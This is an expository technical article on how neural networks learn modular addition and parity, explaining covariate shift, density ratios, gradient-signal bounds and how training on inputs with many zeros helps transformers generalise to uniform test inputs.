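# Out-of-distribution generalisation when neural networks train on non-uniform inputs

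## Learning an arithmetic rule from examples, and what covariate shift is

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a trained model to give correct answers on inputs that come from a different source than its training inputs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs agree with a set of worked examples. Standard theory assumes that the worked examples and the later inputs come from the same source. In practice the sources often differ, usually by accident, because of how the data were collected. In arithmetic, some researchers make them differ on purpose, because a network that learns nothing from evenly sampled examples can sometimes learn from unevenly sampled ones.

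### Modular addition and parity

Modular addition adds N whole numbers, each between 0 and q − 1, and keeps the remainder after dividing the sum by q, the modulus. Adding hours on a clock works this way, with q = 12.

With N = 4 and q = 7, the list 5, 6, 2, 4 has running sums of 5, 11, 13 and 17. The sum passes 7 and then 14, so it wraps twice, and the answer is 17 − 14 = 3. If two of the entries are set to zero, as in 5, 0, 0, 4, the sum is 9, which wraps once and leaves 2. In general, the number of wraps is the sum divided by q, rounded down. In *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026) calculate that evenly sampled entries produce an average of N(q − 1)/2q wraps, ignoring the rounding. This is about 1.7 in the small example and about 8 when N = 16 and q = 257. They attribute the difficulty to the wraps, since networks learn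 ordinary addition easily. Changing any single entry also changes the answer, so a learner has to use the whole list.

Parity is modular addition with q = 2. The entries are zeros and ones, and the answer is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. Theorists often rewrite 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, which turns the sum into a product. For example, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes (−1)(+1)(−1)(−1) = −1, which means the number of ones is odd. In the general version, only k chosen entries enter the product, and the learner has to identify them.

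Much of the recent interest in large sums comes from cryptography. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) starts from Learning with Errors, a mathematical problem on which several new encryption standards rest. An attacker sees lists of random numbers and the slightly noisy dot product of each list with a secret list, reduced modulo q. If the secret contains only zeros and ones, that product is the modular sum of a hidden selection of entries. A network that predicts it well must contain information about the secret. According to the paper's survey of earlier work, the best networks had summed at most six numbers, with moduli no larger than 1,000.

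### How a small transformer learns sums

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of vectors through several layers; in each layer, a mechanism called attention combines information across positions. Saxena and colleagues used a small one, with four layers, four attention heads per layer and vectors of length 256. They generated 10 million distinct lists with their answers and reused them until the network had processed 100 million examples, in batches of 250. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. A run took about three hours on one graphics processor.

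The network takes vectors as input, so the experimenter must choose how to turn each number into one. A token embedding gives every number its own vector, which training adjusts, and the network outputs a score for each possible answer. This scheme does not encode the fact that 5 is next to 6. Stevens, Wenger and colleagues (2024) point out this loss of continuity in *SALSA FRESCA*. They also cite earlier experiments on modular arithmetic in which the learned vectors moved towards a circle during training anyway, with 0 close to both 1 and q − 1. Their angular embedding places the numbers on a circle from the start. It maps a number a to the angle 2πa/q, then to the point on the unit circle at that angle, and a linear layer maps the point to the network's working dimension. The network also outputs a point in the plane, which the experimenter converts to an angle and then to a number. Modular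 addition becomes addition of angles, and a wrap is a full turn.

Researchers score the answers in two ways. Match accuracy is the share of answers exactly right. The more forgiving τ-accuracy counts a prediction ŷ as correct when its distance from the true answer y, measured around the circle, is at most τ times q:

$$\min(|\hat y - y|,\; q - |\hat y - y|) \le \tau q$$

With q = 257 and τ = 0.005, the tolerance is 1.285, so 256 counts as correct when the true answer is 0. A random point on the circle lands within the tolerance with probability 2τ. A τ-accuracy of 1 per cent at τ = 0.005, or of 10 per cent at τ = 0.05, is therefore chance level and means the network has learned nothing useful about the sum.

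### Two distributions and the ratio between them

The experimenter draws training inputs from the training distribution, P_tr, and the test inputs come from the test distribution, P_te. In the modular-addition experiments of both Saxena and Kikuchi, P_te is uniform, so all q^N lists are equally likely.

Let L_f(x) be the loss of a network f on the input x. The population risk of f is its expected loss on fresh inputs from a stated distribution, so there is one risk for training, R_tr(f), and another for testing, R_te(f). Neither is the loss on the finite training set, which a network can drive down simply by storing the examples. The density ratio, w(x) = P_te(x)/P_tr(x), links the two distributions. Multiplying and dividing by P_tr(x) inside the sum gives

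$$R_{te}(f) = \sum_x P_{te}(x)\,L_f(x) = \sum_x P_{tr}(x)\,w(x)\,L_f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_{tr}}\left[w(x)\,L_f(x)\right]$$

The test risk is the average, over the training distribution, of the loss times the density ratio. This requires only that P_tr(x) is positive wherever P_te(x) is. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that statistics textbooks call this the importance-sampling identity. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) applied it to held-out training examples in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*. They proved that weighting each example's loss by the density ratio gives an almost unbiased estimate of the test risk, whatever the loss function or the model.

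With N = 4 and q = 7 there are 2,401 possible lists, of which 1,296, or 54 per cent, are zero-free, meaning that no entry is 0. Suppose the training distribution puts 10 per cent of its probability on zero-free lists and 90 per cent on the others, spread evenly within each group, and that a network gets half of the zero-free lists wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 5 per cent under the training distribution and 27 per cent under the uniform test distribution. The density ratio is 5.4 on zero-free lists, and weighting the training errors by this ratio gives the test error rate, 0.1 × 5.4 × 0.5 = 0.27.

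The identity implies that if the density ratio never exceeds some number W, the test risk is at most W times the training risk. The test risk is therefore zero whenever the training risk is exactly zero, however lopsided the training distribution is, but if the training risk is small and nonzero, the test risk can be up to W times as large.

Sugiyama and colleagues note that, even with a mismatch between training and test inputs, ordinary unweighted training converges to the true function as data accumulate, provided the model family contains that function. It generally fails when the family is too limited. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly distinguishes estimating the test risk without bias, which generally requires the weights, from finding the best predictor, which may not. A small transformer can evidently represent modular addition with good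 accuracy, so having too simple a model seems the lesser danger here. However, the convergence result assumes unlimited data and a perfect minimiser of the loss, whereas real training has neither and stops at a loss above zero.

### Covariate shift, a changed rule, and inputs that training cannot produce

Covariate shift means that the training and test inputs have different distributions while the rule that assigns the correct answer stays the same. The term goes back to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira; "covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable. As an example from ordinary addition, *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers trained to add two, three or four numbers, each sampled uniformly from 0 to 999, and then tested on sums with unusually difficult carries, on closely related operands and on totals near a digit boundary. Uniform sampling rarely produces such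 sums, but it can produce every one of them. If a test sampled uniformly from pairs of equal numbers, each of the 1,000 such pairs would have probability 1/1,000 in the test and 1/1,000,000 in training. The density ratio (test probability divided by training probability) would be 1,000, which is large but finite. Training on modular sums with many zeros is also covariate shift in this sense, as long as the sampler sometimes fills every position with arbitrary numbers.

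A changed rule is a different problem, which Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, discuss under its usual name, concept shift. If the training answers use modulus 7 and the test answers modulus 11, the correct answer for 5, 6, 2, 4 moves from 3 to 6. The density ratio of the inputs offers no help, because it corrects only for how often an input turns up. (An experimenter may still change some training labels deliberately, as Kikuchi and colleagues do with a larger auxiliary modulus, while leaving the inputs alone.)

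Some test inputs have zero probability under the training distribution, so their density ratio is infinite. For example, a network might train only on lists that contain at least one zero and then be tested on lists without zeros. The rules "add modulo 7" and "add modulo 7, but answer 0 if no entry is zero" agree on every possible training example, so more training data cannot distinguish them. The network's behaviour on lists without zeros comes from its architecture and training procedure.

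The risk identity does not hold here either. Fang and colleagues prove that, for a loss that is always positive, the weighted training average falls strictly below the true test risk, because the missing region contributes nothing to that average. Weighted training can still succeed. In their toy problem, the training data cover two squares of a four-square grid and the test data cover all four, and weighted training does well under one arrangement of the classes but fails completely under another. Chen and Xia raise the more basic difficulty that the data do not determine the training rule outside the region that training covers, so there is no definite answer to whether the rule has changed there.

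Something similar happens when a network reads sums as text. *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that character-level transformers do modular addition with high accuracy in the familiar format, but give nearly random answers when the text's position shifts modestly or the prompt uses a template outside the training distribution, even though the arithmetic is the same. A template absent from training has an infinite ratio of test to training probability, so the result doesn't settle what happens under covariate shift with finite ratios.

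### Why a high test score is evidence of a rule

A network could in principle score well by storing answers. For two numbers and q = 97 there are only 9,409 possible lists, and a lookup table would do. Saxena and colleagues chose N = 16 and q = 257 as their base case to rule this out. The number of possible lists is 257^16, or about 3.6 × 10^38, and 10 million distinct training lists cover a fraction of about 2.8 × 10^−32. (The figure in their paper is ten times larger, which fits a count of all 100 million training samples, repeats included.)

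Order does not affect a sum, but even if lists that differ only in order are counted as one, there are about 2.7 × 10^25 of them by direct calculation. The training set covers fewer than one in 10^18 of these. The test set holds 100,000 uniformly sampled lists, none of which are in the training set. A network that answers nearly all of them correctly must be computing something that applies far beyond its training examples.

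How far it extends is less clear. About 94 per cent of uniform lists at this size contain no zeros, and lists with many zeros almost never occur. A network could therefore fail on sparse inputs, those with many entries fixed at zero, with almost no effect on its test score on uniform lists.

### Should training inputs look like test inputs?

Exact arithmetic suits this question because the experimenter can compute the correct answer for every input, including inputs that training never produces. Noisy labels or a change in the rule between training and test cannot explain a wrong answer. The experimenter also writes both sampling programs, so the density ratio can be calculated from a formula. In other settings researchers usually have to estimate it, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes the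 ratio is either bounded or known exactly. However, arithmetic lacks the irregularities of natural data, so a finding about sums may not carry over to photographs or medical records.

Theoretical work has found exceptions to the intuition that the best way to do well on a distribution is to train on it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2021) shows that a mismatch between the training and test distributions can improve generalisation in kernel regression, a classical method of fitting functions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that pretraining on the test distribution is not always best for simplified transformers that infer a task from examples in their input. These results leave open the possibility that the mismatch merely compensates for a poor learning method.

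Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, rules out that reading, at least in principle. He considers the best efficient learning algorithm for each training distribution, where efficient means that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as most of cryptography assumes, then there are families of rules that an efficient learner can learn for a given test distribution only by training on a different one.

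In one of his constructions, each rule has a secret key of n bits, and anyone with the key can compute the rule quickly. The rule's answer on each of n special inputs is one bit of the key, so training on those n inputs alone reveals the whole rule. Uniform samples from all 2^n inputs almost never include the special ones, and the answers on the other inputs look random to any efficient learner.

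Pérez-Guijarro concedes that the example relies on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and he asks whether more natural examples exist. Modular addition may be one, though it would support a weaker claim. At N = 16 and q = 257, Saxena and colleagues report a τ-accuracy of 1.2 per cent at τ = 0.005, roughly chance, when the training lists are uniform like the test lists, and 99.8 per cent when the same architecture trains on a mixture with many more zeros. A program that already contains the formula for modular addition needs no examples, so the task is not hard for every efficient learner. The difficulty must lie in how a network learns the rule from uniform examples.

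## Why uniform inputs can hide a rule that biased inputs reveal

After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the parameters using the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. If the gradient is nearly the same whatever rule produced the answers, the adjustments contain almost no information about the rule. This is nearly true of parity and modular addition on uniform inputs, and parity is the easier case to calculate.

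### The missing signal in a parity

Let f(x) be the network's output, y the correct answer and (f(x) − y)² the loss. The gradient of the expected loss is

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-y)^2\right] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\nabla f(x)\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[y\,\nabla f(x)\right]$$

Only the last term contains the correct answers. It is the average product of the answer and ∇f(x), which lists how the output responds to each parameter. Early in training, ∇f(x) probably depends mostly on single input entries and small groups of them. The gradient is then informative only if the answer correlates with such entries or groups.

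Suppose the input has d independent entries, each +1 or −1 with mean μ, and the answer y is the product of k relevant ones. Multiplying y by a relevant entry x_i cancels that entry, because x_i² = 1, and leaves the product of the other k − 1, whose mean is μ^(k−1). Subtracting the product of the separate means, μ^k × μ, gives the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(y, x_i) = \mu^{k-1} - \mu^{k+1} = \mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2)$$

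An irrelevant entry is independent of the answer, so its covariance with the answer is zero. On uniform inputs μ = 0, so for k of 2 or more the relevant entries also have zero covariance, and the two kinds can't be told apart by looking at single entries. If each entry is +1 three times out of four, then μ = 0.5, and with k = 5 the covariance for a relevant entry is 0.0625 × 0.75, or about 0.047. An average over n examples fluctuates randomly by about 1/√n, so a few thousand examples are enough to show a covariance of this size clearly.

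Larger groups of entries don't help on uniform inputs either, because the answer is independent of any set that leaves out a relevant entry. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that all wrong guesses about the relevant set then look equally wrong. A learner that improves its guess step by step cannot tell whether it is getting closer, and may have to search through every set of k entries.

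Biased inputs make partial progress detectable, because a guess's covariance with the answer grows with each correct entry. If a guessed set and the true set both have k entries and share s of them, the covariance of the two parities is μ^(2k−2s) − μ^(2k). (The paper prints the first exponent as 2k − s, which gives the wrong value when the sets are identical.) With k = 5 and μ = 0.5, the covariance is 0.003 for a guess with one correct entry, 0.06 for a guess with three, and 0.25 for a guess with four.

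Uniform examples contain enough information to identify the correct set of entries. Each example rules out about half of the wrong sets. There are about 1.3 × 10^14 possible sets of 25 entries out of 50, so 50 noise-free examples usually leave only one candidate, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, finds it quickly. Gradient training does not use elimination, and elimination fails once some labels are wrong. Cornacchia and Mossel cite the conjecture that noisy parities are computationally hard for every method when the inputs are uniform.

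### How little the gradient varies between rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this intuition into a bound that holds for every architecture. They fix the network's parameters, pick the target rule h at random from a collection H, and ask how much the gradient varies from one choice to another. They assume that E[h(x)²] is at most 1 for every rule and that E[h(x)h′(x)] = 0 for any two different rules. Then

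$$\mathrm{Var} \le \frac{G^2}{|H|}$$

where |H| is the number of rules and G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of ∇f(x). For the squared loss the reason is short. Uncorrelated rules behave like perpendicular directions, so the squared projections of ∇f(x) onto all of them add up to at most G², and a randomly chosen rule receives on average 1/|H| of that total.

On d uniform entries there are 2^d parities, and any two are uncorrelated. With d = 30, the gradients for different parities typically differ by no more than G/2^15, or about G/33,000. A gradient averaged over n examples has sampling noise of the order of G/√n, so by this rough calculation a batch would need about a billion examples before the difference was as large as the noise. In the paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer of 10d units, enough to represent every parity, did no better than guessing at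 around d = 30. On biased inputs the parities correlate with one another, so the theorem no longer applies.

The bound has an exception. Abbe and Sandon (2020) show in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that gradient descent can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the initial parameters follow a special design that does not depend on the target. Cornacchia and Mossel call the resulting network "rather unconventional", and we can infer little from it about the networks that people normally train.

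A second limitation of the theorem matters more for modular addition. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress that the difficulty comes from choosing the target at random. A parity fixed in advance is not hard in this sense, and they note that a suitable LSTM (a network that reads its input one entry at a time) can compute the parity of all the entries. The sum of all N entries modulo q is also a single fixed target, so the theorem does not prove that a transformer must fail on it. Explaining a failure would require studying the transformer itself.

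### Rules that depend on every entry

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) provides part of that explanation. For a rule that answers +1 or −1, the sensitivity at an input is the number of entries that would each change the answer if flipped on its own. The average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of length n. The parity of all n entries has average sensitivity n, the highest possible. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows like √n, and that of a rule that copies the first entry is 1.

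Attention averages information across positions, so any single entry in an input of length n has an influence of at most about 1/n. To compute a parity, the network must magnify these small differences. Layer normalisation, which divides each vector by its standard deviation, can do this when the standard deviation is very small, but slight changes to the parameters then alter the magnification drastically. Hahn and Rofin prove that, as n grows, even a tiny random change to the parameters of a wide transformer that computes parity changes its outputs by a mean square of about 1. A network that outputs 0 for every input has the same mean squared error when the correct answers are ±1. A transformer can represent parity, but the solution lies in an extremely narrow minimum of the loss.

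In one study, researchers trained transformers on uniform ±1 strings of 4 to 30 entries, with ten random starts for each rule and length. The loss valley for parity narrowed steadily as the strings grew longer, while for rules such as majority it stayed wider by orders of magnitude. They also trained transformers on between an eighth and a half of all strings of length 10, labelled by random functions. The transformers generalised to the remaining strings with functions less sensitive than the true ones. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* likewise finds that sensitive functions occupy a vanishingly small region of the parameter space, even when a transformer can represent them.

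These results make failure likely but do not prove it. Hahn and Rofin's theorem applies to transformer encoders in the limit of very long inputs, and it describes the shape of the loss rather than the path that training takes through it. Their experiments also include 39 runs in which a transformer learned the parity of 25 uniform entries, so uniform inputs evidently do not make a fixed parity of that size impossible to learn. In those runs, the loss dropped suddenly when the valley narrowed.

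Sensitivity alone also cannot explain why biased inputs help. Flipping a relevant entry flips a parity's answer on every input, so bias does not change the rule's sensitivity. Bias helps by making some simpler rules partly right. Suppose 25 entries are relevant and each is +1 with probability 0.98. The rule "answer −1 if any relevant entry is −1, and +1 otherwise" is then correct about 92 per cent of the time, because inputs seldom contain two or more relevant entries of −1. On uniform inputs, the same rule is right about half the time. Gradient training can find such a rule first and refine it later, provided that the training distribution also contains inputs on which the simple rule fails.

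### The same calculation for modular addition

The parity calculation carries over to modular addition if each number becomes a point on a circle. Choose a modulus M, write each entry as z_j = exp(2πi x_j/M), and write the answer as the product Y = z_1 z_2 ⋯ z_N, since multiplying such points adds their angles. Let the entries be independent, each with mean m = E[z_j], a complex number inside the circle. The complex conjugate, marked by a bar, reverses an angle, so that z_1 times its conjugate is 1. This plays the part that x_i² = 1 played for parity:

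$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y, z_1) = \mathbb{E}[Y\bar z_1] - \mathbb{E}[Y]\,\overline{\mathbb{E}[z_1]} = m^{N-1} - m^{N}\bar m = m^{N-1}(1-|m|^2)$$

The covariance between a single entry and the answer has size |m|^(N−1)(1 − |m|²), which is the parity formula when M = 2. If M = q and the entries are uniform, the q possible points are evenly spaced around the circle, so their mean m is 0 and no single entry covaries with the answer when N ≥ 2. As with parity, groups that leave out at least one entry are no more informative. For example, when N = 4 and q = 7, suppose the first three entries are 5, 6 and 2, which sum to 13. Adding a uniform fourth entry makes all seven remainders equally likely, so a network that has learned to combine three of the four numbers still can't do better than guessing.

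Suppose each entry is 0 with probability p and otherwise uniform. An entry of 0 corresponds to the point 1, and the points for uniform entries average to zero, so m = p. The covariance is then p^(N−1)(1 − p²), which is the parity formula with p in place of μ. The table gives the covariance for different amounts of bias.

| Entries in the sum or parity | p or μ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
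| 5 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.12 | 0.067 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.000023 | 0.039 | 0.042 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.000000045 | 0.015 | 0.029 |

A moderate bias is enough to reveal the rule in lists of five entries but is nearly useless for lists of 25. For lists of N entries, the covariance is largest when the squared bias equals (N − 1)/(N + 1), and this maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/N. For N = 16, the best p is about 0.94, which leaves an average of one filled entry per list.

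If the filled entries are uniform and independent, the average of Y times the conjugate of z_1 equals the probability that all the other entries are zero, however the sampler places the zeros. This signal comes from lists in which the other entries are all zero and the answer is therefore the first number. Lists with two filled entries show how two numbers combine, lists with three extend the pattern, and so on. Likewise, the correlation between the answer and the sum of any r chosen entries is the probability that the remaining N − r are zero. On uniform inputs these probabilities are negligible, so the gradient has to come from the interaction of all 16 entries at once.

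The distribution with the strongest signal is not the best one for training, though. With p = 0.94 and N = 16, the sampler fills every position with probability about 3 × 10^−20, but nearly all uniform test lists have every position filled. The training distribution therefore needs to include fuller lists as well.

Learning with Errors has a counterpart to the parity bound. Takhanov (2025), in *The informativeness of the gradient revisited*, bounds the gradient's variance for inputs that are lists of n numbers, with a randomly chosen secret and a prime modulus q. Ignoring factors that depend on the network and the loss, the bound is about q^(1−n/2) for uniform inputs. It loosens to about q·a^(−n/2) if the inputs are drawn uniformly from a smaller range, 0 to a − 1. For n = 16 and q = 257, these expressions are about 10^−17 for the full range and 0.004 for inputs from 0 to 3.

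Takhanov traces the difference to collision entropy, which measures how rarely two independent draws from the input distribution coincide. Sparse inputs have lower collision entropy than uniform ones, so they too loosen the bound. A looser upper bound allows an informative gradient but does not guarantee one, though Takhanov reports experiments with sparse secrets that agree with the prediction. His theorem, like the one for parities, assumes a randomly chosen rule. For the plain sum of all N entries, the covariance calculation is a more direct argument, but it describes only the available signal and does not show how a transformer uses it.

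### Positive distribution shift

*Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of how a mismatch between training and test distributions can help learning. It studies covariate shift. The learner receives examples drawn from a training distribution and labelled by the true rule, possibly with a fraction η of the labels flipped. It succeeds if, within a stated number of examples and running time, its expected error on the test distribution comes within any chosen ε of the lowest error that a rule in the class can achieve. The shift is positive when it makes learning easier than it would be if the learner trained on the test distribution.

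In the most generous variant of the definition, the training distribution may be chosen based on the rule itself. Medvedev and colleagues prove that gradient descent can then learn every rule that a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can compute, even with noisy labels. They describe the proof as a form of "cheating". The training distribution encodes the circuit by making some inputs slightly more frequent than others, and a specially built network decodes the frequencies without using the labels. Constructing such a distribution requires already knowing the rule.

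In the more useful variants, the training distribution may depend on the test distribution and on the class of rules, such as "all parities of 50 entries", but not on which rule in the class is correct. In the deterministic variant, the experimenter uses one fixed distribution. In the randomised variant, the experimenter draws a distribution at random and then draws all the training examples from it.

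Parities are learnable in the deterministic variant. Half of the training inputs are uniform, and in the other half each entry is independently +1 with probability 1 − 1/d. For each entry, the algorithm averages the product of that entry and the answer. It then splits the entries into two groups by these averages and takes the higher group as the relevant set. With d = 50, 25 relevant entries and no label noise, the average is 0.188 for relevant entries and 0.173 for the rest. Irrelevant entries correlate with the answer because an entry of +1 makes it more likely that the input came from the biased half, where the answer is also more often +1. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to separate the two values. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as d² and the running time as d³. Since the algorithm recovers the exact rule, it works for every test distribution.

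This theorem concerns a counting procedure, not a neural network. For gradient descent, Medvedev and colleagues prove a weaker result about a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, with a penalty on large weights and settings that depend on k. The training distribution is also slightly different, with one half giving each possible number of +1 entries the same probability. The bound on the number of examples grows as d^9, apart from logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε and the noise. For d = 50, d^9 is about 2 × 10^15, more than the 2^50 distinct inputs, so this result establishes polynomial growth but little about training at realistic sizes.

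Medvedev and colleagues tested ordinary gradient training on a parity of 25 entries out of 50. They jointly trained both layers of a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, using fresh batches of 64 examples for a million steps. The inputs were uniform, strongly biased (μ = 0.96), or an equal mixture of the two. Only the network trained on the mixture generalised to uniform inputs, and it did so whether 0, 2 or 5 per cent of the labels were flipped. For k = 25, the covariance is largest at a bias of 0.961, very close to the 0.96 used here.

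Medvedev and colleagues argue that the benefit of such a shift is often computational rather than statistical. The case is strong for parity, where about 50 uniform examples determine the rule when there is no noise, and a number that grows only with k log d is enough even with noise. Uniform inputs therefore already contain the necessary information, and biased inputs make it accessible to a method that works through correlations. The paper also suggests that this computational benefit is the main reason choosing training data well helps in current practice, but the support is indirect: large networks need a number of examples comparable to their number of parameters, but finding the right parameters is hard in the worst case. In other settings, such as choosing the best proportions for a mixture of tasks that were already learnable, the benefit is that fewer examples are needed.

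### Random biases

A fixed bias that works for parities can fail for other rules. For example, if the entries are independent ±1 variables with mean μ, the rule x_1x_2 − x_1/2 has covariance (μ − 1/2)(1 − μ²) with x_1. This covariance is zero at μ = 0.5, even though the rule depends on x_1. An experimenter who doesn't know the rule can't be sure that a fixed bias avoids this problem, but a bias drawn at random will almost never exactly equal the bad value.

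Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, develop this idea mainly for inputs made of d normally distributed numbers. The output is a function g of a single weighted sum of these numbers, plus noise. When the inputs have a mean of zero, the difficulty for gradient descent depends on the information exponent of g, which is the lowest degree at which g has a non-zero component when expanded in a standard family of polynomials. If this exponent, I, is larger than 2, gradient descent that uses each example once needs about d^(I−1) examples. The function g(t) = t² − 1 has exponent 2, because it has no linear component. If the mean of t shifts by μ, g becomes t² + 2μt + μ² − 1, which has a linear component of 2μ.

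Cornacchia and colleagues prove that a random shift creates a linear component of reasonable size with high probability, uniformly over a broad class of functions that satisfy certain regularity conditions. They call the shift small, although it moves each input's mean by about as much as the input varies. If g is known, two-stage gradient descent needs only about d ln² d examples. It trains on shifted inputs until it finds the rough direction of the weighted sum, then on unshifted inputs. The guaranteed success probability is just under one half, which is the best possible here because a random starting point lies on the wrong side half the time. If g is unknown, a modified procedure with a shallow network needs on the order of d² log d examples.

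A junta is a Boolean rule that depends on only a few of the d entries, such as a small parity. When the inputs are given a random bias, every relevant entry correlates noticeably with the answer, and gradient descent on a two-layer network learns any junta from about d² examples. Medvedev and colleagues observe that this result does not show whether what the network learns on biased inputs carries over to uniform ones.

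Medvedev and colleagues fill that gap by training on a mixture in which half of the inputs have a randomly chosen bias for each entry and half are uniform. Their theorem again requires stylised training, with one layer at a time and a special loss, and it guarantees the test error only up to a constant factor that depends on the number of relevant entries. They also trained both layers together in the ordinary way, with the squared loss, on a rule that depended on 9 of 50 entries. The network learned far faster from the mixture than from uniform inputs. For a similar rule with 7 relevant entries, the advantage grew as they added irrelevant entries.

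### When identical distributions rule out learning

All the positive results so far compare training distributions for particular methods. Pérez-Guijarro's theorem covers every efficient method. It shows that, if one-way functions exist, some classes of rules can be learned efficiently only when the training and test distributions differ. His first proof uses a code much like the one in Medvedev and colleagues' circuit theorem. It encodes the information needed to compute the rule in the training distribution by making an input twice as probable when the corresponding bit is 1, and the learner recovers the bits by counting how often inputs appear. Pérez-Guijarro concedes that this looks artificial, because such a distribution may be impossible to sample efficiently. His second proof, which hides a secret key in the labels of a few special inputs, avoids this problem.

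The negative half of his theorem covers every learner that runs in polynomial time, including gradient training of any network of polynomial size. The positive half relies on a purpose-built decoder, so it does not show that gradient training would succeed on the better distribution. The obstacle to learning from the test distribution is again computational, since a polynomial number of examples from it would be enough to learn the same rules with unlimited computing time.

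A helpful distribution isn't always available. Medvedev and colleagues show that the randomised variant of their framework is essentially as powerful as a learner that chooses all its inputs in advance and sees the rule's output on each. Earlier cryptographic results imply that some simple circuits are hard to learn even if the learner can choose each input after seeing the previous outputs. Therefore, no training distribution chosen without knowledge of the rule can make all polynomial-size circuits efficiently learnable. If the distribution may depend on the rule, the circuit theorem guarantees success only on a network built to read the code. It is an open question whether an ordinary network with ordinary initial parameters could also learn every such rule from a well-chosen distribution.

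## Training modular addition on inputs with many zeros

When each entry is set to zero independently, the proportion of zeros that gives the strongest signal leaves almost no lists without zeros in the training set. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by varying the number of zeros from one list to the next, so that the training set includes sums with every number of nonzero terms from 1 to N.

### How the sampler builds a list

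For each list, the sampler first draws n, the number of filled entries, with probability

$$g(n) = \frac{1}{C\sqrt{N-n+1}}, \quad n = 1,\dots,N, \qquad C = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The sampler then draws n numbers uniformly from 0 to q − 1, adds N − n zeros and shuffles the list. With N = 4, the probabilities that n is 1, 2, 3 or 4 are 18, 21, 25 and 36 per cent, respectively. For example, if q = 7, n = 2 and the drawn numbers are 5 and 4, the shuffled list might be 5, 0, 0, 4, and the answer modulo 7 is 2. Each drawn number can itself be 0, with probability 1/q.

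The paper defines the variable in its formula as the number of zeros. Taken literally, that definition would make the all-zero list the most common training example, at about 15 per cent of the set when N = 16, and lists with no zeros among the rarest. The paper's description of the formula only makes sense if the variable is the number of nonzero entries, as Kikuchi and colleagues define it when they restate the method.

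With N = 16, lists have an average of 10.3 filled entries. About 15 per cent are full, and 34 per cent have eight or fewer filled entries. Lists with a single filled entry make up 3.8 per cent, so a batch of 250 contains about nine of them. Under the uniform distribution with q = 257, the probability that a list has at least eight zeros is about 7 × 10^−16.

Saxena and colleagues tried several rules for drawing n. The best ones, including this one, produced relatively few very sparse lists. Accuracy fell when the training distribution moved too far from the test distribution, as measured by KL divergence.

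### Predicting a point on a circle

The network reads each number as a point on the circle and outputs a point (u, v) in the plane. If the correct answer is y, the target is the point (a, b) at the angle 2πy/q. The loss is the squared distance to the target plus a small penalty:

$$\ell = (u-a)^2 + (v-b)^2 + \alpha\left(r^2 + \frac{1}{r^2}\right), \qquad r^2 = u^2 + v^2$$

The penalty keeps outputs away from the centre of the circle, where a point has no angle. Early in training, the output contains no information about the answer, and the possible targets are spread evenly around the circle. The expected squared error of an output at distance r from the centre is then 1 + r², so squared error alone would pull every output towards the centre. The 1/r² term prevents this because it grows without bound as r approaches 0. With α = 0.0001, the expected loss at this stage is lowest at r ≈ 0.1,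 so the output keeps a direction that training can adjust.

The penalty seems to protect against failed runs but to matter little when training goes well without it. With the four-layer network, N = 16 and q = 257, τ-accuracy at τ = 0.005 was 99.8 per cent with the penalty and 99.9 per cent without it. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2024, used a twelve-layer network and α = 0.01. Over four runs at N = 20 and q = 257, average match accuracy was 99.8 per cent with the penalty and 77.2 per cent without it, and the worst run without it reached 53.8 per cent.

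The circle itself makes a larger difference, especially on the output side. The October 2024 version gives the match accuracy for all four combinations of input and output:

| Input | Output | N = 20, q = 257 | N = 50, q = 257 | N = 20, q = 769 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Circle | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.2% |
| Tokens | Circle | 99.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Circle | Tokens | 82.5% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
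| Tokens | Tokens | 73.2% | 9.1% | 0.5% |

Saxena and colleagues suggest that the input side matters less because the learned token vectors move towards a circle anyway, as they did in earlier experiments. When they trained the later network with a separate output score for every answer, the scores formed a narrow bell curve around the correct answer, with a width of about 0.01q. The network still approximated a regression on the circle, but less accurately when q was large.

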